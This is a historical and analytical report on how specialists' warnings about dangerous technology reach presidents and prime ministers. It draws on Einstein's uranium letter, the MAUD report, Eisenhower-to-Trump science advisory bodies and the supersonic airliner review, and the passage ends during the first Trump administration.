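# How technical warnings about fast-moving technology reach heads of government

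## What a technical warning is and who carries it to the top

A technical warning is a message from specialists to people in power that a technology, or another hazard only specialists can assess, has become dangerous enough to call for a decision. Many warnings need to go no further than a regulator or minister. Others have to reach the head of government, the president or prime minister, because the response takes money, secrecy or emergency powers that no lower official can authorize. Heads of government are seldom scientists, so they depend on advisers, councils, agencies and sometimes friends to tell them what physicists knew about uranium in 1939, or what engineers knew in 2026 about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time.

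Most research on warnings comes from the study of intelligence, where the danger is usually an enemy attack. *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (Davis, 2002), written for the CIA, defined strategic warning as seeing an important change in a threat in good time and communicating it effectively to the officials who must prepare for it. Cynthia Grabo, a US analyst who specialised in warning for some thirty years, was stricter about communication. In *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), she wrote that no warning exists until the policymaker has received it, and "he must know that he has been warned."

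Specialists can often check a technical warning before it reaches the head of government, because other laboratories can usually repeat a physicist's experiment. Warnings about an enemy are harder to check because generals hide their plans. Checking a technical warning takes time, however, and the leader can't do it personally.

### Four steps at which a warning can fail

Specialists have to notice the danger, someone has to carry the news to the head of government, and the head of government has to understand it and act. Each of these four steps has clearly failed in the past.

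US analysts failed to notice that Iraq was about to invade Kuwait in 1990. For a year beforehand, they repeatedly told officials that Iraq was unlikely to start a war soon. Davis recounts that they assumed Iraq needed several years to recover from its long war with Iran, and that so many analysts shared this assumption that they rarely examined it. Getting their judgment to officials faster would not have helped, because it was wrong.

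The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 is the standard example of news that nobody passed to the right people. According to the publisher's account of Wohlstetter's classic study *Pearl Harbor*, several US agencies held parts of the relevant information, but bureaucracy delayed some of it, security rules kept some from being shared, and nobody at the centre put it together.

A warning can be misunderstood even when the right person reads it carefully. In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies jointly judged that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a senior member of the board behind the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65-35 in favour of an attack. The planner was startled, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean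 much lower odds. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked his fellow board members what they had meant, and that their answers ranged from 20-80 to 80-20, though they had all agreed to the wording. He drew up a table that tied phrases to numbers ("probable" meant about 75 percent, give or take 12), but colleagues who disliked such precision resisted it, and he gave up trying to make it official.

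Yugoslavia is also an example of a failure to act on a warning. In October 1990, US intelligence agencies told policymakers in a formal estimate that the country might soon cease to exist. According to a later CIA account, the estimate was unambiguous and no agency dissented. The estimate had "no apparent impact on policy".

A leader who hears a warning and decides not to act has not necessarily failed. Frank Press, science adviser to President Carter, remembered Carter telling his staff that he accepted their technical evaluation but would take another course for political reasons. Press thought this reasonable. Ikani (2025) sensibly argues in *Beyond the Binary* that leaders do their part when they take a warning seriously and accept or dismiss it on its substance. Ikani grades warnings from full success to complete failure on three scales, for the analysis, the path through the organisation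 and the politics. The political scale covers both understanding a warning and acting on it. Kent's story is a reason to grade these separately, because plainer wording would have helped the planners in 1951 but not the policymakers who understood the 1990 estimate.

### Transmission time and response time

Two durations make it possible to compare warnings. Transmission time runs from when specialists knew of a danger to when the head of government heard of it. Response time runs from then to the first official act that followed.

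Suppose that on 1 March engineers in two imaginary countries, Northland and Southland, discover that anyone with an internet connection can open the gates of a common type of dam. In Northland their report passes through a laboratory director, a regulator, a ministry and a cabinet committee before it reaches the prime minister on 1 June. She orders the dams disconnected from the internet on 3 June. In Southland the chief scientist telephones the prime minister on 2 March, but the prime minister sets the matter aside and doesn't give the same order until 3 June. Both countries are exposed for 94 days. In Northland the warning takes 92 days to reach the prime minister (the transmission time), and she takes two days to act on it (the response time). In Southland the transmission time is one day and the response time is 93 days.

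A rule that let engineers write straight to the prime minister could save Northland three months but Southland one day at most. Southland needs a remedy aimed at the prime minister, such as a duty to answer in writing within a week, or a plan agreed beforehand for which finding triggers which order. A duty to answer would help Northland very little. Ikani argues more generally that when analysts detect a threat and pass it on properly but leaders ignore it, calling the whole process a failure invites scapegoating and misdirected reform.

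Both numbers have limits. Specialists rarely all learn something on the same day, so the starting date depends on whose judgment counts. Response time measures only how soon the first official act came, whether that act was an emergency order or the creation of a committee. Both periods must also fit within the time the danger allows. A channel that takes three months is adequate for a hazard ten years away. By contrast, Ikani cites the last messages about a Japanese attack, which arrived on the morning of 7 December 1941, when it may have been too late for effective military action.

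### Who carries the warning

Seven kinds of carrier recur, and most governments have several of them at once.

- A science adviser in the leader's own office. The US president's adviser usually also directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House science office.
- A council of outsiders, who advise the leader while keeping their jobs in universities and companies. The president appoints the members of the US version, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST).
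- A chief scientific adviser in the civil service. The UK's Government Chief Scientific Adviser (GCSA) advises the prime minister and cabinet, and usually chairs SAGE, the expert group that the government convenes in emergencies.
- An office that serves the legislature, such as the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST). It briefs members of Parliament, so its findings reach the prime minister only if someone else takes them there.
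- A technical testing body. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's testing centre, known as CAISI until it took a new name in autumn 2026, examine frontier AI models themselves. They produce evidence of their own, but they sit inside departments, some way below the leader.
- The intelligence briefing, which has a regular claim on the leader's time. A technical danger competes there with wars, coups and terrorism.
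- A personal contact or a company executive. A friend of the president can skip every layer of government. An executive may know more about a product than any official does, and also has money riding on what the government decides.

People tend to overrate the influence of a single adviser close to the leader. Pielke (2015), in *Lessons from 50 Years of Science Advice to the US President*, mocks the "mythology" of a great man, usually a physicist, who whispers truth into the president's ear. Government also has far more voices now than when a handful of scientists could sway a president. A reviewer in *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* (Issues in Science and Technology) describes the lone scientist as "lost in the din".

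### Why speed, accuracy, independence and access conflict

A good channel would carry warnings to the leader's office quickly, accurately and free from political pressure. No carrier does all of this, because arrangements that improve one quality tend to damage another.

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of military intelligence, supplied the usual terms for the conflict between speed and accuracy. A signal is a clue that points to the real danger, and noise is the irrelevant or contradictory clues around it. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) summarises her finding that the United States had the relevant clues before Pearl Harbor in 1941 but missed them among "a plethora of irrelevant ones". The signals looked obvious only afterwards. Wohlstetter wrote that there was plenty of evidence at the time for all the wrong interpretations.

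Each layer of review between specialist and leader removes some noise, but it also takes time and may remove the warning itself. Grabo thought that bringing more people into a judgment often diluted it for the sake of unanimity, and that in crises the most nearly correct view had often belonged to a minority within each agency. She wanted experienced dissenters to be guaranteed a hearing. But the fact that a minority often proved right does not show that most minorities are right, since nobody knows how many dissenters warned of attacks that never came. According to Davis, neither the CIA's analysts nor their critics even kept a tally of successful warnings.

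Davis describes how analysts who wait for hard evidence usually warn too late, while those who warn without it risk not being believed. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) model this dilemma formally in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*. In their model, an analyst assigns a probability to each possible scenario, updates the probabilities as signals arrive, and chooses between alerting the leader now and waiting to learn more. The choice depends on how fast the crisis is moving, what the leader cares about, and how much lead time a response needs.

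If a disaster has a one in ten chance of happening and would cost $50 billion, the expected loss is $5 billion. A $1 billion precaution that would prevent it is therefore worth taking, although nine times out of ten it will prove unnecessary. If the precaution takes 30 days to put in place and the disaster could come in 40, the specialists have ten days to check their work. Applying their model to Pearl Harbor, Blum and Paté-Cornell conclude that such reasoning might have given leaders valuable information even though each possible attack looked fairly unlikely. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, similarly concludes from Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War that military planners who count on an unmistakable warning risk disaster.

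Leaders still have reasons to wait. One who acts on a false alarm visibly loses political capital and reputation, as The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* points out. A warning that works can also look like a false alarm, because the disaster never happens. According to King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded*, Christoph Meyer, who led a large European study of conflict warnings, asked whether scholars had been too hard on leaders by exaggerating the quality of the warnings they receive and underrating the difficulty of knowing whom to believe. That difficulty is severe for a leader with no technical training, to whom two physicists who disagree look equally expert.

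Trust can give an adviser access to a head of government, but earning it can compromise the adviser's independence. Peter Gluckman, then New Zealand's chief science adviser, argued in principles excerpted by Curry (2014) that advice must reach the head of government or the relevant department directly and uncensored, and that its structure must protect it from political interference and premature filtering. American experience shows how hard it is to have both access and independence. George Keyworth won Ronald Reagan's trust partly by flying to California to talk to Reagan's daughter, whose antinuclear activism worried the president, according to Physics Today's *What it takes to be a presidential science adviser* (2016). Neal Lane, who advised Bill Clinton, thought the adviser must publicly support the president's policies, whatever his private view, but without making misleading statements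 about the science.

Advisers who speak independently can lose their jobs, or at least appear to lose them for that reason. Australia's chief scientist, Penny Sackett, said publicly in 2010 that her country was acting too slowly on global warming, and she left her post within nine months. Physics World's account quotes a science policy scholar who did not know how far the two events were connected, but other advisers could still conclude that speaking out puts their jobs at risk.

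Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist, gave the field its best-known account of what an independent adviser should do. *Making sense of science in policy and politics* contrasts several roles. The science arbiter answers factual questions, the issue advocate argues for one course of action, and the honest broker sets out the available options and leaves the leader to choose. Pielke defines the broker's role as "an effort to expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice" (quoted in Adler 2007, *Devaluing Science*). He is most critical of the stealth advocate, who presents a political preference as a scientific finding.

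Technical warnings fit Pielke's scheme awkwardly. "This reactor design can explode" is a finding and "shut the reactors tonight" is advocacy, but a frightened engineer will tend to say both together. A carrier who separates them gives the leader a more accurate picture and keeps the next warning credible. Pielke thinks a committee brokers options better than any individual can, but committees are slow. He accepts that the expert's proper role depends on the situation, and that an expert facing an approaching tornado should behave differently from one advising on abortion policy. Much of the argument over a technical warning is about how closely the situation resembles the tornado case.

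Some critics doubt that honest brokers exist. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay from 4S, a society of science and technology scholars, draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom's idea that all analysis serves somebody's interests. On this view, the best an expert can do is be a "thoughtful partisan", who has a side and still tries to help solve the common problem. That is probably the fairer standard for a company executive who brings a president bad news about the company's own product. The president needs to know what the executive stands to gain, and needs someone else who can check the claim.

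### What the cases record

This report compares the cases on five facts: when specialists knew, when the head of government heard, who carried the news, what changed on the way, and what the government then did. Along the way, someone may have dropped a caveat, turned a probability into a certainty, or attached a recommendation to a finding. The report includes two cases about disease rather than technology, mad cow disease and Covid-19, because they are among the best documented failures of scientific advice to leaders.

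## The uranium warning to Roosevelt, 1939 to 1941

In January 1939 physicists in the United States learned that a uranium atom can split when it absorbs a neutron. If the splitting atom released neutrons, these could split more atoms, and the chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, borrowed $2,000 and rented a gram of radium to look for those neutrons. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected them in one afternoon at Columbia University.

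Columbia's physicists had already disagreed about the danger of a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi first answered Szilard's fears with "Nuts!" When Isidor Rabi pressed him, he put the chance at ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard tells the story in his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*. He recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst.

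### Why the physicists went through Alexander Sachs

Fermi was the first to take the news to the government. In March 1939 he explained uranium to a Navy committee in what Szilard called "his cautious way". According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official US account of 1945, the Navy expressed interest, asked for further news and did nothing more. A Navy adviser, Ross Gunn, phoned another physicist to ask whether Fermi was a Fascist. In July Szilard asked Gunn for money, and Gunn replied that the Navy had almost no way to support such research.

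By then Szilard had calculated that uranium embedded in graphite, which slows neutrons down, might well sustain a chain reaction. He worried that Germany would buy the ore that Belgium mined in the Congo. He and Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, drove to Long Island to see Albert Einstein, who knew the Belgian queen. Their first plan was for Einstein to write to a Belgian minister and give the State Department two weeks to object. "This goes to show how 'green' we were," Szilard wrote later. A fellow refugee sent him to Alexander Sachs, an economist at the Lehman Corporation who had worked for the New Deal and informally advised Roosevelt. Sachs told him that the departments were no use and offered to personally deliver a letter from Einstein to the president.

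Szilard understood the physics but had little influence. That October he asked the Union Carbon and Carbide Company to lend him $2,000 worth of graphite, and it refused. To reach Roosevelt, he relied on Einstein's fame and Sachs's access. None of the physicists knew how much a president would read, so Szilard drafted a short letter and a long one, and Einstein signed the long one, dated 2 August 1939. Einstein told Roosevelt that a large chain reaction now looked probable and "extremely powerful bombs" conceivable, and he hinted that Germany was already working on uranium. He also proposed that the president ask someone he trusted, perhaps unofficially, to keep the physicists and government departments in touch and to help raise private money (letter reprinted in Carnegie Endowment 2005).

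### How Sachs presented it

Szilard sent Sachs the letter on 15 August, with a four-page technical memorandum. Sachs did not deliver them until 11 October. The FDR Library's *Found in the Archives* (2011) attributes the delay to the outbreak of war. In the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter*, Roosevelt already had the letter and took two months to see Sachs, which is hard to reconcile with Szilard's recollection that Sachs still had it. By late September Szilard, Wigner and a third Hungarian, Edward Teller, had agreed to give Sachs two more weeks before trying another route.

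The transmission time is 70 days if counted from Einstein's signature and 222 days if counted from the experiment of 3 March. The longer figure fits the definition better, although few physicists besides Szilard thought a bomb likely in March. Two thirds of the 222 days had passed before anyone wrote to the president.

Sachs insisted on speaking to Roosevelt in person because he thought public figures were "punch-drunk with printer's ink". He later claimed that "No scientist could sell it to him." According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017), he read out his own summary, which covered nuclear power and medicine before bombs. Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about finding the money. When Sachs returned for breakfast the next day, Roosevelt said that Sachs wanted to "see the Nazis don't blow us up". He then called in his aide, General Edwin Watson, and told him,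 "This requires action." Sachs is the source for that exchange, and writers have since embellished it. Robert Jungk's version, reprinted in Infoproc's *Contingency, History, and the Atomic Bomb* (2018), includes a bottle of brandy from Napoleon's time.

Sachs's message combined verifiable physics with an unverifiable suspicion about Germany, and the suspicion persuaded Roosevelt. The German programme turned out never to have come close to a bomb.

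### The Uranium Committee

On 19 October, eight days after Sachs's first visit, Roosevelt told Einstein in *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein* (1939) that he had convened a board to investigate uranium "thoroughly". Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, chaired the board, called the Advisory Committee on Uranium, which included one officer each from the Army and the Navy. Roosevelt had acted quickly, but the committee had no money of its own, and Briggs was also still running the bureau.

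Szilard's group went into the 21 October meeting intending to ask only for the government's endorsement, which they hoped would persuade foundations to fund the work. Money came up by accident, and the Army's representative, Colonel Adamson, asked how much they needed. Szilard said $2,000 for graphite, or perhaps $6,000 with some follow-up experiments. Adamson then told them that it took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars anyway. Wigner politely replied that in that case somebody should look again at the Army's budget, and Adamson told them they could have the $2,000.

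The committee's notorious $6,000 budget was Szilard's own figure. Days later, Szilard (1939) told Briggs in *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future* that a full test would need about 100 metric tons of graphite and 10 to 20 tons of uranium oxide, with no assurance of success.

The committee reported to Roosevelt on 1 November and mentioned atomic power and an atomic bomb as possibilities. The physicists then heard nothing. Briggs did not report the transfer of the $6,000 until 20 February 1940, 132 days after Sachs's first visit. Szilard noted that nobody in the United States ran any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

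Szilard tried the same channel again. He sent a journal a paper on how to build a graphite reactor and let the government know he would publish it unless somebody acted. Einstein wrote to Sachs, Sachs wrote to Roosevelt on 15 March 1940, and Roosevelt proposed another meeting of the committee. Briggs at first wanted to leave out Szilard and Fermi because the subject was secret. Both attended in late April, but the committee put off any definite recommendation until Columbia had finished measuring how many neutrons graphite absorbs.

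In May 1940, measurements showed that graphite absorbed fewer neutrons than expected, which made a graphite reactor more likely to work. On 15 June an advisory group that Briggs had assembled recommended spending about $140,000. Szilard remembered Briggs announcing at that meeting that he would dissolve the group as soon as the meeting ended. Briggs feared that if the government spent half a million dollars and the reaction failed, Congress might investigate and find that the advice had come from foreigners. Szilard and Fermi were not yet US citizens. Columbia got a contract for $40,000 on 8 November.

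Briggs was slow, partly because he had to ask the Army and Navy for every dollar and because the evidence in 1940 pointed more clearly to a source of power than to a weapon. He did ask for an impartial review of the whole question in the spring of 1941.

### The British report and Oliphant's visit

Einstein could say only that uranium bombs were conceivable. The evidence that one could be built came from Britain. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that splits most readily, would explode with the force of thousands of tons of TNT. The British government set up a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to examine the idea. In July 1941 the committee concluded that a bomb was feasible and that Britain or its allies could have one in time to affect the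 war.

American physicists could have seen much of this earlier. The Frisch–Peierls memorandum went to Washington, but officials there did not circulate it, according to the Nuclear Museum. Briggs also received MAUD papers and put them in his safe. Mark Oliphant, the Australian physicist who led the Birmingham laboratory, discovered this when he visited the United States in August 1941. He formed a low opinion of Briggs and then took the case to Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley, one of the most influential physicists in the country.

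In September, Lawrence and his colleague Arthur Compton met in Chicago with James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior figure in the government's weapons research, and pressed the matter with him. Conant admitted that he had argued for shelving uranium research until after the war, but he changed his mind. According to the Nuclear Museum, he said that if such a weapon was possible, "we must do it first".

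Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that the government's scientific liaison office in London sent a draft of the report in July to Conant and his superior, Vannevar Bush, who had access to the president. Briggs kept the news from the physicists on his committee, but Bush did not need Oliphant's trip to learn of it. Oliphant's contribution was to get other scientists to urge Bush and Conant to act on it.

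### Bush's briefing of October 1941

In June 1940 Roosevelt made Bush, a former dean of engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), chairman of the new National Defense Research Committee, which paid universities and companies to work on weapons. Blank (2023), in *Before there was Oppenheimer there was Vannevar Bush*, traces the committee's founding to the frustration of Bush, Conant and other science administrators with the slow American approach to advanced weapons. Roosevelt put the Uranium Committee under Bush, and a year later put him in charge of a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development.

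On 9 October 1941, six days after Conant received the official MAUD report, Bush met Roosevelt and the vice-president, Henry Wallace. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Bush summarised the British findings, discussed cost and duration, and stressed that all of this was uncertain. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible but not to go beyond research and development without consulting him again. He agreed to pay for the work from a special source and to confine policy discussion to six people, himself included. On 11 October, two years to the day after Sachs's first visit, Roosevelt wrote to Winston Churchill suggesting that their countries coordinate their work.

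The response time was two days. The transmission time was 86 days counted from the MAUD report of 15 July, longer than for Einstein's letter, and about nineteen months counted from the Frisch–Peierls calculation. Bush's direct access to Roosevelt therefore did not get the news to him any faster.

The news reaching Roosevelt had become more accurate by late 1941. On 6 November, a National Academy of Sciences panel under Compton estimated that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, and that separating the metal would cost $50 million to $100 million. Bush forwarded this to Roosevelt on 27 November and pointed out that the American estimates were more conservative than the British ones. In a progress report the following March, *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*, Bush (1942) wrote that they might be in a race, but that he had "no indication of the status of the enemy program".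 Sachs had given the president a summary with the hopeful part first, while Bush gave him a range and told him where the experts differed.

Roosevelt took 53 days to answer the November report. In his note of 19 January 1942, he wrote "V. B. OK" and advised Bush to keep the report in his own safe. Before this reply, Bush had already appointed programme chiefs, and on 18 December the uranium section had given Lawrence $400,000, more than the government had committed to all its uranium projects up to November. The contracts that Bush listed for Roosevelt in March 1942 total about $2.6 million.

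### Did the letter start the bomb programme?

The usual account credits the 1939 warning with starting the American bomb programme. The FDR Library says the action Roosevelt demanded of Watson evolved into the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, and Szilard's admirers often trace the bombing of Hiroshima directly to his drafts. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons who writes the blog Nuclear Secrecy, disagrees. He describes the 1939 effort as a programme to "see if bombs are worth worrying about", and he finds little movement in it before late 1941. In his view, the decision that gave the United States a bomb by 1945 came in mid-1942, when Roosevelt approved full-scale production on the basis of a report from Bush and Conant. Several countries had research programmes during the war, but only the United States went on to production.

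Spending figures support Wellerstein's account. According to Smyth, the government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total by November 1941, while MIT's Radiation Laboratory, which worked on radar, had a budget of several million dollars. The Nuclear Museum elsewhere dates the moment when the United States "stepped up to the plate" to the MAUD report, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that the letter led to the Manhattan Project.

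The letter still led to the purchase of the graphite that Fermi measured in 1940 and to the committee that Bush took over. The American Museum of Natural History's *The Manhattan Project* takes a middle view, that Einstein helped initiate the effort and that findings in 1940 and 1941 made it a priority. That seems about right, since Szilard and Sachs started government research on uranium, and the MAUD scientists and Bush turned it into a bomb programme.

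Infoproc argues that a one-year delay might have kept atomic weapons out of the war, which would make Sachs's breakfast with Roosevelt historically important. But the government lost about that much time after Roosevelt had agreed to act, since nearly thirteen months passed between the breakfast and Columbia's first contract.

### One meeting and a standing office

Sachs could get Roosevelt to call for action, but he had no staff, no money and no authority over Briggs. When the work stalled, he could only write to the president again, and Roosevelt sent him back to the same committee. Bush could commission a panel, sign a contract or replace a chairman, and he would be seeing Roosevelt again. According to Wellerstein, he would win Roosevelt's approval for an idea and then present it to other officials as the president's own, so that they could hardly argue with it.

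Such a line is weak because it carries only what the person holding it believes. Bush did not press for a larger uranium effort for more than a year after taking his post in June 1940, because he and his colleagues doubted that the work would yield a weapon rather than just power, according to the Nuclear Museum. That was a reasonable view of the evidence they had, and they changed it because evidence also reached them from people outside Briggs's committee, in London, Birmingham and Berkeley. If only Briggs had received the British papers, Bush would have had little to tell the president in October 1941.

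The arrangement also depended on two particular men. Roosevelt never told Harry Truman, his last vice-president, about the bomb. When Truman became president in April 1945, he inherited decisions about its use without knowing what Roosevelt had intended. Later presidents tried to give scientific advice a more permanent place in the White House.

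## The White House science office and the president's council

The present arrangement goes back to 1951, when Harry Truman set up a Science Advisory Committee of outside scientists in the Office of Defense Mobilization. In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, Dwight Eisenhower moved the committee into the White House and renamed it the President's Science Advisory Committee. James Killian, the president of MIT, chaired it and became Eisenhower's full-time science adviser.

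The physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel described the committee's influence and decline in *Advice and Dissent* (1974). In their account, the committee and the Office of Science and Technology, the adviser's staff from the Kennedy years on, existed mainly to give the president independent advice. The scientists could check the sometimes self-serving recommendations that departments sent to the White House.

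In November 1957 the Army proposed a defence against nuclear missiles that would take three years and cost $6.7 billion. Eisenhower consulted the committee and rejected the proposal because the technology was not good enough. John F. Kennedy attacked this decision in the 1960 campaign, but once he was president his science advisers quickly persuaded him that Eisenhower had been right.

Lyndon Johnson heard similar advice in 1967, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff and leading members of Congress were pressing him to deploy a system. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, brought in everyone who had served as presidential science adviser or as the Pentagon's director of research. All but one told Johnson why they opposed the plan. Primack and von Hippel write that Johnson "was not impressed".

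On 18 September 1967 McNamara announced a small system to defend against Chinese missiles. In the same speech he cited the scientists' unanimous opposition to a large system against Soviet missiles, but did not mention that all but one of them had also opposed the small one. They had advised Johnson in confidence, so listeners could easily assume they supported the plan.

### The supersonic airliner

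In June 1963 Kennedy committed the government to developing an airliner that would fly faster than sound. Such an aircraft produces a shock wave that people hear as an explosion, the sonic boom, across a strip of ground tens of miles wide. Kennedy told Congress that the project might have to change or stop if engineers could not solve the technical problems, the aircraft could not cover its costs, or the boom disturbed the public too much.

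The Federal Aviation Administration, which ran the project, tested public tolerance in 1964 by subjecting Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for five months. More than 15,000 people complained, and only 73 percent of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the noise. Meanwhile, the aircraft's design weight grew, reaching 750,000 pounds by 1969, more than twice Kennedy's target. Its boom during acceleration would have been stronger than the level his proposal had compared to close-range thunder.

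Richard Nixon ordered two reviews on taking office in January 1969. Senior officials from several departments conducted one of them, and their environmental panel concluded that the boom would be "intolerable by a very high percentage of people affected". Richard Garwin, a physicist on the Science Advisory Committee, led a panel of outside experts for the other. His panel recommended that the government cancel the development contracts and stop paying for the prototype. Garwin's own list of his work, *My Seven Decades of Science “Advising”*, dates the report to March 1969.

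On 23 September 1969 Nixon announced that the supersonic airliner project would go ahead, because he wanted the United States "to continue to lead the world in air transport". In their chapter on the airliner, Primack and von Hippel argue that all three dangers Kennedy had listed had come true by then. Nixon's one concession was a promise that the airliner would not fly at supersonic speed over the United States.

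The Garwin report worked well as a warning to Nixon, who was entitled to weigh national prestige against the experts' findings. The trouble began when Congress, which had to approve the funding, asked what the experts had found. In April 1970 Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, wrote to Representative Henry Reuss that the report would stay confidential and that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that the report was "highly critical" of the project. Primack and von Hippel believe that DuBridge meant to deceive Reuss. Garwin testified to Congress against the airliner.

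The American Civil Liberties Union sued for the report on behalf of Gary Soucie of Friends of the Earth and a representative of the Sierra Club, both environmental groups. According to ELR's *Garwin Report Release Moots Soucie v. David* (1971), a note in an environmental law journal, the trial court ruled that the science office was part of the president's own staff and so did not have to obey the Freedom of Information Act. On 13 April 1971, in *Soucie v. David*, the federal appeals court in Washington reversed that ruling, holding that the office was a government agency and the Garwin report an agency record. The government released the report that August, after Congress had ended the project, whose development had cost nearly a billion dollars.

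Primack and von Hippel give most of the credit for stopping the airliner to public opposition. William Shurcliff, who had been Vannevar Bush's liaison with the Manhattan Project, ran the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom from his home. The group had about 4,000 members, and Shurcliff gave newspapers maps of the areas that would hear the boom. Garwin's panel had sent its advice to the president, the only person who could stop the project alone. When he declined, the decision passed to Congress, which was not allowed to read the advice.

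### The end of the committee and the 1976 Act

Edward David replaced DuBridge and resigned in 1973, complaining that Nixon would not listen to him. According to Physics Today, Nixon responded by dissolving the committee and the adviser's post. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2020), however, the committee's members offered their resignations as a formality, and Nixon accepted them and appointed no replacements. He also abolished the Office of Science and Technology. The National Science Foundation took over its civilian work, and the National Security Council took over its military work.

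Nixon's motives are harder to establish. By 1973 Garwin had opposed him on the airliner, and several former presidential advisers had testified against missile defence, so Nixon had reason to see outside scientists as opponents. But Garwin's panel had reported almost four years earlier, and David had complained of being ignored, which suggests Nixon had stopped using the scientists well before he got rid of them.

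Nixon could abolish all this because it rested on presidential orders and habit. Killian, by then retired from MIT, led a committee that argued for restoring science advice to the White House, and he took its report to Gerald Ford shortly before Ford became president. Ford chose to rebuild the office through legislation, and on 11 May 1976 he signed the National Science and Technology Policy, Organization, and Priorities Act, which created OSTP and the post of director. A president now needs Congress to change the law to close the office.

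### One adviser, two posts

Under the 1976 Act, the OSTP director advises on the scientific side of issues "that require attention at the highest level of Government". The Senate must confirm the director and up to four associate directors. Congress funds the office ($7.96 million in 2023) and can call the director to testify.

Most presidents have given the director a second post, Assistant to the President for Science and Technology. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2023) explains that the Senate does not vote on this appointment and that Congress cannot require the president to make it. An assistant belongs to the president's senior staff and can advise in confidence. Government lawyers have argued that Congress cannot force such close advisers to testify at all, but congressional committees and the only court to rule directly on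 the question have disagreed.

A scientist who is both director of the science office and assistant to the president can warn the president frankly in private and explain policy to Congress in public. But Congress may not learn which warnings the president has heard. The title of assistant also shows rank. George W. Bush's adviser, John Marburger, and Donald Trump's first-term adviser, Kelvin Droegemeier, were directors only, while Joe Biden gave his adviser a seat in the Cabinet.

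The Act does not require a president to listen to the director or to rely on the director alone. The president can appoint a separate adviser on any subject, and Trump has done so for AI.

### How the council works

George H. W. Bush created the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) by executive order in 1990. It has no statute of its own, so each president renews it every two years or lets it lapse, and can dismiss members at will. *Public advocates, private advisors* (Evans and Matthews, 2024) covers its first 33 years, using its records and interviews with 19 former members.

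The science adviser chairs or co-chairs the council, although officials rarely lead federal advisory committees. Members may suggest subjects for study, but the adviser approves them after consulting the president, the chief of staff and other senior staff. A member who wants to warn about something the White House would rather not discuss may therefore never get permission to start a study. Officials can also comment on drafts. George H. W. Bush's adviser, Allan Bromley, circulated the council's reports to the Cabinet before he finished them.

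Federal law requires the council to announce its meetings at least 15 days ahead and open them to the public, unless there is a reason, such as national security, to close them. Subcommittees, which write most of the reports, can meet in private. Bromley's council gave its seven reports to Bush and published none until publishers sued OSTP for access to the council's papers. All seven then came out in December 1992, a month before Bush left office.

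No rule limits how long a report may take. A subcommittee does the research and drafting, with help from a few staff and a government-funded research institute, and the full council then has to approve the text. Because public meetings require advance notice, even a finished report may wait two weeks for one. Garwin's 1969 review took two months, which was quick for a full review. If a danger is too urgent for that process, members can tell the president in a closed session, or the science adviser can tell the president without them.

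A lack of money also slows the work. PCAST's budget averaged about $600,000 a year before 2012, while the old Science Advisory Committee had more than $10 million a year in today's money. When Bromley needed more money for the council in 1991, Bush's budget director made him ask a senator to take it from one of the president's own space programmes. David Shaw, a member of Bill Clinton's council, himself paid for a report on computers in schools.

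Most of the council's reports are about how to support science, and few are warnings. PCAST lists reports from late 2024 on groundwater, nutrition research and recruiting scientists into government. The council can move faster in an emergency. In 2009, Barack Obama's first year in office, it advised him in a report on the H1N1 flu pandemic. Evans and Matthews credit that report with the creation of a White House directorate for pandemic preparedness, which did not open until 2015.

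### Empty posts and the first AI reports, 2017 to 2024

Trump left the OSTP director's post empty for nearly two years after taking office in January 2017. The office's staff fell from about 135 under Obama to about 35 in the first months. Congress gave OSTP about $5.5 million every year from 2014 to 2020, so it did not cause the drop. During his term, Trump filled one of the four associate director posts, all of which Obama had filled. For much of this time the senior official was Michael Kratsios, a deputy chief technology officer who had come from an investment firm.

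The Senate confirmed Droegemeier, a meteorologist, in January 2019. Trump appointed the members of PCAST only after that, and he never met them. The law had kept the office open, but for two years there was no science adviser to whom a specialist could bring a warning for the president.

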